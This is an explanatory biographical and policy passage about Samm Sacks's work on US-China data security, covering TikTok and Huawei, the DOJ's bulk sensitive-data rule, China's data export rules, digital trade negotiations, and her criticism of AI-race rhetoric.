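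Sacks also told the committee that she was "a little bit skeptical" that Chinese AI companies could win customers outside China. TikTok, an app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance that uses machine learning to choose videos for each user, was already a counterexample. A year later, Scott Wallsten interviewed her for the Technology Policy Institute's podcast, Two Think Minimum, and said TikTok was providing "enormous competition" to Facebook and Instagram.

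### Apple, TikTok and access to data

On March 4, 2020, Sacks testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Dangerous Partners* hearing, which Senator Josh Hawley chaired. Hawley had called Apple and TikTok "two sides of the same coin" and had introduced a bill to stop companies from sending Americans' data to China or Russia or storing it there. Apple and TikTok both declined to testify.

In *Data Security and U.S.-China Tech Entanglement*, an article based on this testimony, Sacks (2020) argued that Hawley was combining two separate problems. Apple in China holds mostly Chinese users' data. The danger is that the Chinese government will use it against dissidents, which she considered an ethical problem for the company. TikTok in the United States holds Americans' data, so the danger is to national security.

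She also disputed the idea that Beijing can see any data it wants. Officials have to request data, and companies often resist. The ride-hailing company Didi at first refused to give police data for an investigation into the murder of passengers, and Alibaba and Tencent would not give their transaction records to a government credit program. Local officials have reason to compromise because they also have to deliver economic growth. Government agencies also withhold data from one another, and no central database holds all of it.

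Sacks conceded that the Chinese government can get the data if it insists, so her examples do little to reassure anyone worried about those rare cases. They are better evidence against the claim that every Chinese company works for the state. She needed to rebut that claim because she wanted Congress to regulate companies by what they do with data, whatever their nationality.

Instead of Hawley's bill, Sacks proposed a national privacy law limiting what any company could collect and keep. Such a law would also help against hackers. A rule aimed at Chinese companies would not have stopped Chinese state hackers from stealing the records of about 145 million Americans from Equifax, an American credit bureau that had failed to fix a known security flaw.

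She added that Hawley's bill would encourage other countries to keep their data at home, and that American companies would then lose some of the international data they needed to develop AI. A US official had told her that Indian officials were already citing the bill to defend India's data localization plans, which the US government had lobbied against.

### Huawei and TikTok in the June 2020 interview

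The Trump administration had gone much further against Huawei. A week after the House hearing, the Commerce Department began requiring American companies to get a license to sell to Huawei. A year later, the department extended the requirement to foreign chipmakers that used American equipment, above all Taiwan's TSMC. In her June 2020 interview with Two Think Minimum, Sacks said that the new rule would badly damage Huawei, because the company could design its own chips but needed others to make them. She also said that Huawei should not be in American networks.

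She objected to the side effects. She had heard that foreign companies were starting to avoid American parts because they saw them as politically risky. She preferred to replace Huawei gradually, perhaps through open standards that would let network operators mix equipment from different suppliers, though she admitted she did not know that subject in detail. She was right about the damage to Huawei, whose revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. But the company recovered, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China.

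Sacks doubted that Beijing would store teenagers' TikTok dance videos for 20 years to blackmail the few who later applied for security clearances. She was more concerned that outsiders could not see how TikTok decided which posts to remove, though she thought the same was true of American platforms. The privacy law she proposed would have done little about this, since it dealt with collecting and keeping data.

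Sacks expected the two countries to decouple partially. She thought companies that wanted to operate in both would have to separate their Chinese and American businesses, as TikTok was trying to do. She would see expelling TikTok as a sign of complete decoupling. Less than two months later, on August 6, President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with the parent companies of TikTok and the messaging app WeChat. About a week later, he moved to make ByteDance sell TikTok (Sacks, 2020, *Addressing the Data Security Risks of US-China Technology Entanglement*).

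Courts blocked the TikTok ban, and President Biden withdrew it in 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app's American business or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump, back in office, repeatedly delayed enforcement. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American business, with ByteDance keeping just under 20 percent. Americans can still use TikTok, so the outcome is closer to the partial decoupling Sacks expected. But it took the kind of forced sale she had hoped privacy rules would make unnecessary.

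### The Women's Tech Summit and later testimony

At the 2019 House hearing, where three of the four witnesses were women, Sacks criticized the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for its all-male panels. She later set up the U.S.-China Women's Tech Summit, a series of private discussions among women on subjects such as AI, export controls and biotechnology. The summit is meant to give women more influence in the field and let them speak candidly. Because the meetings are off the record, it is hard to tell what they have achieved.

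In March 2021, while senior American and Chinese officials were trading insults at a summit in Alaska, a group of women from the United States, China and Europe met online to discuss internet censorship. Sacks described the meeting in *Changing the Face of Sino-American Relations*, an article reprinted by Zawya that she wrote with Anne-Marie Slaughter, the chief executive of New America and a former head of policy planning at the State Department. They proposed that the two governments revive broad talks or hold several narrower dialogues at once, including one on cybersecurity and data privacy. Women would lead the American side of that dialogue, since they held or were about to take many of the relevant posts. Anne Neuberger, for example, was the deputy national security adviser for cyber policy.

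They argued that talks on many subjects would show that the countries still needed to cooperate, and that women in visible roles would set a good example for women everywhere. They also argued that diplomacy depends on personal trust. Hillary Clinton and the Chinese state councilor Dai Bingguo had bonded partly over their children and grandchildren, which helped their governments through a crisis.

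The case for broader talks is stronger than the case that women should lead them. Slaughter and Sacks took as their model a 2016 dialogue that had produced agreements on every subject, with two men, John Kerry and Jack Lew, leading the American delegation. Slaughter and Sacks acknowledged that replacing men with women would not by itself bring harmony, and they wanted leaders to build personal ties "regardless of gender".

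Sacks returned to the Senate on December 7, 2021, to testify before a Finance subcommittee about data security and cross-border data flows. She told the senators that she also advised corporate clients on China's technology policies (Sacks, 2021, *Testimony of Samm Sacks*), a connection that had drawn criticism at her 2015 hearing. On September 13, 2022, she appeared before a Judiciary subcommittee considering how to protect Americans' private information from hostile foreign powers (New America, 2022, *Congressional Testimony*).

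## Yale and the study of US and Chinese limits on data transfers

Sacks kept her fellowship at New America when she became a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center. She probably started at Yale between May 2019, when her House biography did not mention the post, and June 2020, when she gave an interview to Two Think Minimum.

The center does research to improve American understanding of China and supports legal reform there. It dates from 1999 and took its present name in 2016, when, as the Yale Daily News reported, Joseph Tsai gave it $30 million in honor of his father. Tsai was then executive vice chairman of Alibaba, a company Sacks has both defended and criticized. The center's founder and director, Paul Gewirtz, told the Yale Daily News that a 2018 partnership with the Brookings Institution would include closed-door meetings with Chinese counterparts.

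### Twenty-one measures

On February 28, 2024, President Biden signed an executive order to keep Americans' sensitive data out of China and other "countries of concern". The next day, DigiChina, which Graham Webster still edited, published *Mapping U.S.–China Data De-Risking* (Sacks, Luo and Webster, 2024). The report lists the main steps each government had taken to control data moving between the two countries, beginning with Biden's order. Yan Luo is a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling and advises companies on Chinese data rules.

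The report updated a 2020 DigiChina survey of technological "decoupling", which had also covered subjects such as export controls and travel. The new report covered only data and adopted the Biden administration's word "de-risking". Data de-risking means limiting data transfers to a rival country for security reasons without ending them.

Sacks and her co-authors listed twelve American and nine Chinese measures, newest first, and explained what each did and why it mattered. Grouping the entries by what they control makes the two lists easier to compare.

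| What the measure controls | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data abroad | Order on bulk sensitive data (2024); bill on lists of service members (2023, not passed) | Genetic data rules (2019); Data Security Law and PIPL (2021); security assessments (2022); standard contracts (2023); draft exemptions (2023) |
| Technology suppliers and products | Supply chain orders and rules (2019–2023); grounding of drones with Chinese parts (2020); app bans, later revoked (2020); RESTRICT Act (2023, not passed) | Critical infrastructure rules (2021); reviews of network products (2021) |
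| Investment and stock listings | Wider CFIUS reviews (2020); order on data risks in those reviews (2022) | Reviews of companies listing abroad (2021) |
| Particular industries | Identity checks on cloud customers (2024, proposed) | Car data rules (2021) |

Until 2024, the American government mostly reviewed deals one at a time. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, could step in if a Chinese investor wanted a stake in a company with data on more than a million people. But it could not step in if a data broker, a company that trades in personal records, sold the same data to a Chinese buyer. Biden's order was meant to close that gap.

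American officials also worried about what Beijing could learn by combining datasets. On this point, the report quotes Sacks and Swire's *A Framework for Assessing U.S. Data Policy Toward China*, which weighs policies by their effects on the economy, security and privacy.

From September 2022, China required companies to pass a security assessment by its internet regulator, the CAC, before sending personal data abroad if they handled data on a million people, or had already sent abroad data on 100,000 people or sensitive data on 10,000. A year later, most of the companies that had applied were still waiting for approval. In September 2023 the CAC published draft rules that would exempt most routine transfers, such as staff records and hotel bookings.

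Sacks and colleagues concluded that the US and Chinese governments had moved slightly closer together. Beijing had found that checking almost all data transfers hurt growth and foreign investment, while some in Washington had come to see a commitment to free data flows as an obstacle to preventing harm. Both governments were now trying to determine which data posed a security risk.

That is a fair reading of the two drafts, but the American order applied only to named countries, whereas the Chinese rules covered transfers to any country. The Chinese rules also always required an assessment for "important data", but only the car industry had a definition of the term, so Chinese companies in other industries had to guess what it covered.

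AI appears in the report mainly as a reason that large datasets have become valuable. The exception is the proposed rule on cloud computing, which would have required American providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was partly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the advanced chips that export controls prevented them from buying. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

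### What became of the two drafts

China finished its rules first. The CAC issued them on March 22, 2024, effective immediately. A company can now send abroad ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without any filing, ten times the limit in the draft. The rules also exempt transfers needed to manage staff or to carry out a contract with the person, such as a flight booking. Companies need not treat data as "important" unless the authorities have told them it is or published a notice saying so.

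However, the final rules were stricter than the draft on sensitive data. The draft set the same limits for all personal data. The final version requires a filing or certification for sensitive data on even a few people, and a full assessment once the data covers 10,000 people.

The Department of Justice turned Biden's order into a final rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, on January 8, 2025, after two rounds of public comment. The rule bans American companies from selling bulk sensitive data to China and five other countries, and from giving them access to bulk human genetic data. Companies can still hire Chinese suppliers and employees or accept Chinese investors, but must follow federal security requirements if any of them would have access to bulk data.

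The rule has applied since April 8, 2025. The Department of Justice enforced it leniently for the first 90 days and, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Enforcement Countdown* (2025), planned full enforcement from July 8. The duties to audit and report began that October, according to the department's *Data Security* page.

Sacks and her co-authors had warned that the proposal might reach much further than its stated purpose, and they were right, at least for advertising. Apps and websites often contain code that sends users' details to outside advertising companies, and if one of those companies is Chinese, the rule can treat this as a sale of data. By October 2025, *Ad tracking tools subject to further scrutiny under US bulk data rule* (Yuan, 2025) was describing new obligations for the industry.

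Another question in the report was whether the rule would restrict people who live in China but are not Chinese citizens. It does, unless they are American citizens or permanent residents. It was harder to say whether the rule would stop skilled state hackers, who can steal data instead of buying it. The security requirements may help a little, but they apply only to companies that do business with the listed countries.

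The US adopted other measures faster than the report had suggested. In April 2024 Congress banned data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China in any quantity. The Commerce Department used its supply chain powers, which it had rarely exercised before, to ban Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, in 2024 and Chinese software and parts for internet-connected cars in 2025.

### Where a runner's location data can go

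Suppose an American company has a running app with 5,000 users and stores their routes. The American rule applies to data that locates phones to within 1,000 meters, once the data covers more than 1,000 devices in a year, so the company cannot sell the routes to a buyer in Shanghai. It can let a contractor there work on them if the company meets the security requirements. It can sell them to a German company if the contract forbids resale to China.

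The rule would still apply if the company removed the users' names. A route that starts at the same house every morning identifies the runner anyway. With only 500 users, the company could sell the routes, except for data from places on a government list, such as military sites, which the rule covers however few users the company has.

Suppose a Chinese company has the same app and wants to send its users' routes to its parent in California. Chinese law treats a person's movements as sensitive information. The company has to assess the risks and, where it relies on consent, ask users for separate consent to the transfer. If it has 5,000 users, it must also file a standard contract with the CAC or obtain certification. If it has 50,000, it needs a security assessment and may be refused. It would face the same steps if its parent were in Germany. The privacy law doesn't cover truly anonymous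 data, but routes around a military base could still count as "important data", as similar records from cars already do.

The 2024 easing changed little for this company because the 2022 rules already included the threshold of 10,000 people for sensitive data. China has mostly relaxed its control over ordinary business records, so the convergence that Sacks and her co-authors described is much weaker for the kinds of data that most worry US officials.

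### The retreat from digital trade rules

In October 2023 the Office of the United States Trade Representative dropped its support for several WTO proposals that would have protected cross-border data flows and companies' source code, and banned forced data localization. Cory and Sacks (2023) criticized the decision in *China Gains as U.S. Abandons Digital Policy Negotiations*, published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Nigel Cory worked on trade policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies.

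The USTR said it needed room to regulate at home. Cory and Sacks answered that Beijing defended its own restrictions in the same way, and that trade rules had not stopped anyone from passing fair laws. California's privacy law, for example, had remained in force under a North American trade agreement that protects data flows. They also cited the European Union's AI Act as proof that trade rules on source code were harmless, but the EU did not adopt that law until the following year.

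Their most interesting argument was that data localization in other countries gives Chinese cloud companies an advantage over American ones. American companies prefer to serve a whole region from one data center, and they contest improper requests for data. Chinese rivals such as Alibaba's cloud business will build a center in each country and do what that country's government asks. This fits poorly with Sacks's 2020 Senate testimony, in which she used Alibaba as an example of a company that resisted officials in China. Alibaba may behave differently abroad, but the article gives no evidence of that.

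According to the Stimson Center's *The Biden Digital Trade Policy That Wasn’t*, the Biden trade team took its position because it believed that the digital economy gave companies unprecedented monopoly power and new ways to abuse it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and eleven other Democrats congratulated the administration when it also halted digital trade talks with Asian countries, as Doherty reported in *US Retreat From Digital Trade Talks Confounds Attys* (2023). Cory and Sacks replied that big technology companies can afford duplicate data centers and small ones cannot. This is a good argument against localization, but it does less to answer people who worry that trade rules will protect the largest companies from regulators.

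American policy was less settled than the article's title implied. Three days after the change at the WTO, the United States signed a G7 statement supporting free data flows. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* called this curious. The text that WTO negotiators published in July 2024 left out data flows and localization, but the Trump administration again pushed for free data flows in talks with individual countries. Cory and Sacks had feared that Indonesia might return to localization, but in 2025 it promised Washington that companies could transfer personal data to the United States.

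### The case for tighter limits

Sacks's preference for narrow restrictions depends partly on her view that Chinese companies can sometimes refuse the state. A Hoover Institution (2023) essay describes a very different system, in which the Party forces every company into a national data infrastructure that takes in as much of the world's data as possible and lets out very little. Under that system, the security services could access any customer data that a Chinese-controlled company holds.

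The CAC's decision to relax its export rules a year later counts against the claim that China lets out as little data as it can. Recent events give less support to Sacks's view on access. One of her examples in 2020 was the ride-hailing company Didi. The next year Didi listed its shares in New York, reportedly against official advice, and the government opened a security review and later fined the company about $1.2 billion. Chinese companies that saw this will be more hesitant to refuse a government request.

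Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, wants limits on specialized AI training data, which the Justice Department's rule was not written to cover. AI developers used to collect most of their training material from the internet, but they now also pay companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor to create specialized material. Dagher argues that American companies are selling such data to Chinese laboratories, and that the US government could use existing law to stop them. He published the article in September 2026, two months after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones.

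The United States is inconsistent in restricting the chips that Chinese laboratories use to train their models while largely ignoring the data they train on. The Justice Department's rule does not fill this gap because it protects information about people, which a set of expert-written programming exercises may not contain.

Sacks does not appear to have answered Dagher. Her 2019 test for export controls would allow a ban only if the technology was essential to the military and hard to obtain elsewhere. Most training data would probably fail that test, since Chinese companies can hire their own experts to write it. Dagher could reply that making good data takes time and that even a delay is useful. The test does not address that argument because it depends on whether a rival can get a technology, not how soon.

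### China in American AI politics

In 2026 Sacks has commented on AI mainly to criticize how Americans talk about China. That spring, some supporters of the technology industry were blaming Chinese propaganda for local opposition to AI data centers. She told Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, that Chinese state media tend to exploit arguments Americans are already having and were probably "riding that wave". This seems plausible, since residents have their own reasons to object, such as electricity bills. But it is an expert's judgment, and neither she nor the article measures how much influence the Chinese state media coverage had.

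More broadly, Sacks objects to the use of China to justify any policy. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," she said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, calling this an open secret in Washington. The article describes companies citing Chinese competition to argue for military contracts, looser copyright rules and less regulation. Sacks wanted people to ask whose agendas the rivalry serves. She told Capelouto that the term "national security" loses its meaning if it is applied to every issue.

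She has used the argument herself. In their 2023 article, she and Cory wrote that American lawmakers often invoke China on weak grounds, but that "the China card" was legitimate against the USTR because Beijing clearly stood to gain. This is consistent with her advice, since some policies do help China, but the advice is hard to follow because nearly everyone who brings up China believes their own case is legitimate.

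Sacks also thinks talk of an AI race makes cooperation on safety harder. She was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said this made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark at a conference is weak evidence, though the speaker had direct experience of the debate.

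She went back a year later and described the visit in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference. Moonshot had a rather bare booth, where visitors could win free use of its models by following the company on social media. Sacks looked at actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints. She also attended smaller sessions on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), where speakers discussed whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers.

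Sacks returned to data protection when she raised the problem of applying privacy laws to AI agents, though she did not propose a solution. These laws require a company to say why it wants someone's data, obtain consent and collect no more than it needs. All of these rules are hard to apply to an agent because it may be unclear in advance what data a task will require.

Her byline on that piece lists the Johns Hopkins institute but not Yale. Jessica Chen Weiss launched the institute in 2025 to bring more "rigor and reason" to the discussion of China, according to the China and the World Program's *CWP alum Jessica Chen Weiss Launches the SAIS Institute* (2025).

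### Berlin and the book

In spring 2025 Sacks was a lecturer at the American Academy in Berlin. On May 21 she gave an Academy talk, *The United States, China, and the Future of AI and Global Innovation* (2025), at the city's museum of medical history. It dealt with how relations between the two countries might affect new technologies and global supply chains. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, joined her for the discussion.

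Sacks was also still working on the book she had been writing in 2020, then titled *Data and Great Power Competition*. By October 2023 she had a publisher, the University of Chicago Press, and ChinaFile described the subject as US-China relations and the geopolitics of data privacy and cross-border data flows. In 2025 the American Academy in Berlin called it a book on "data and trust in an era of strategic rivalry with China". The mention of trust is new and may reflect a change in the argument or only in how she presents it. As of December 2026, the book does not seem to have come out.
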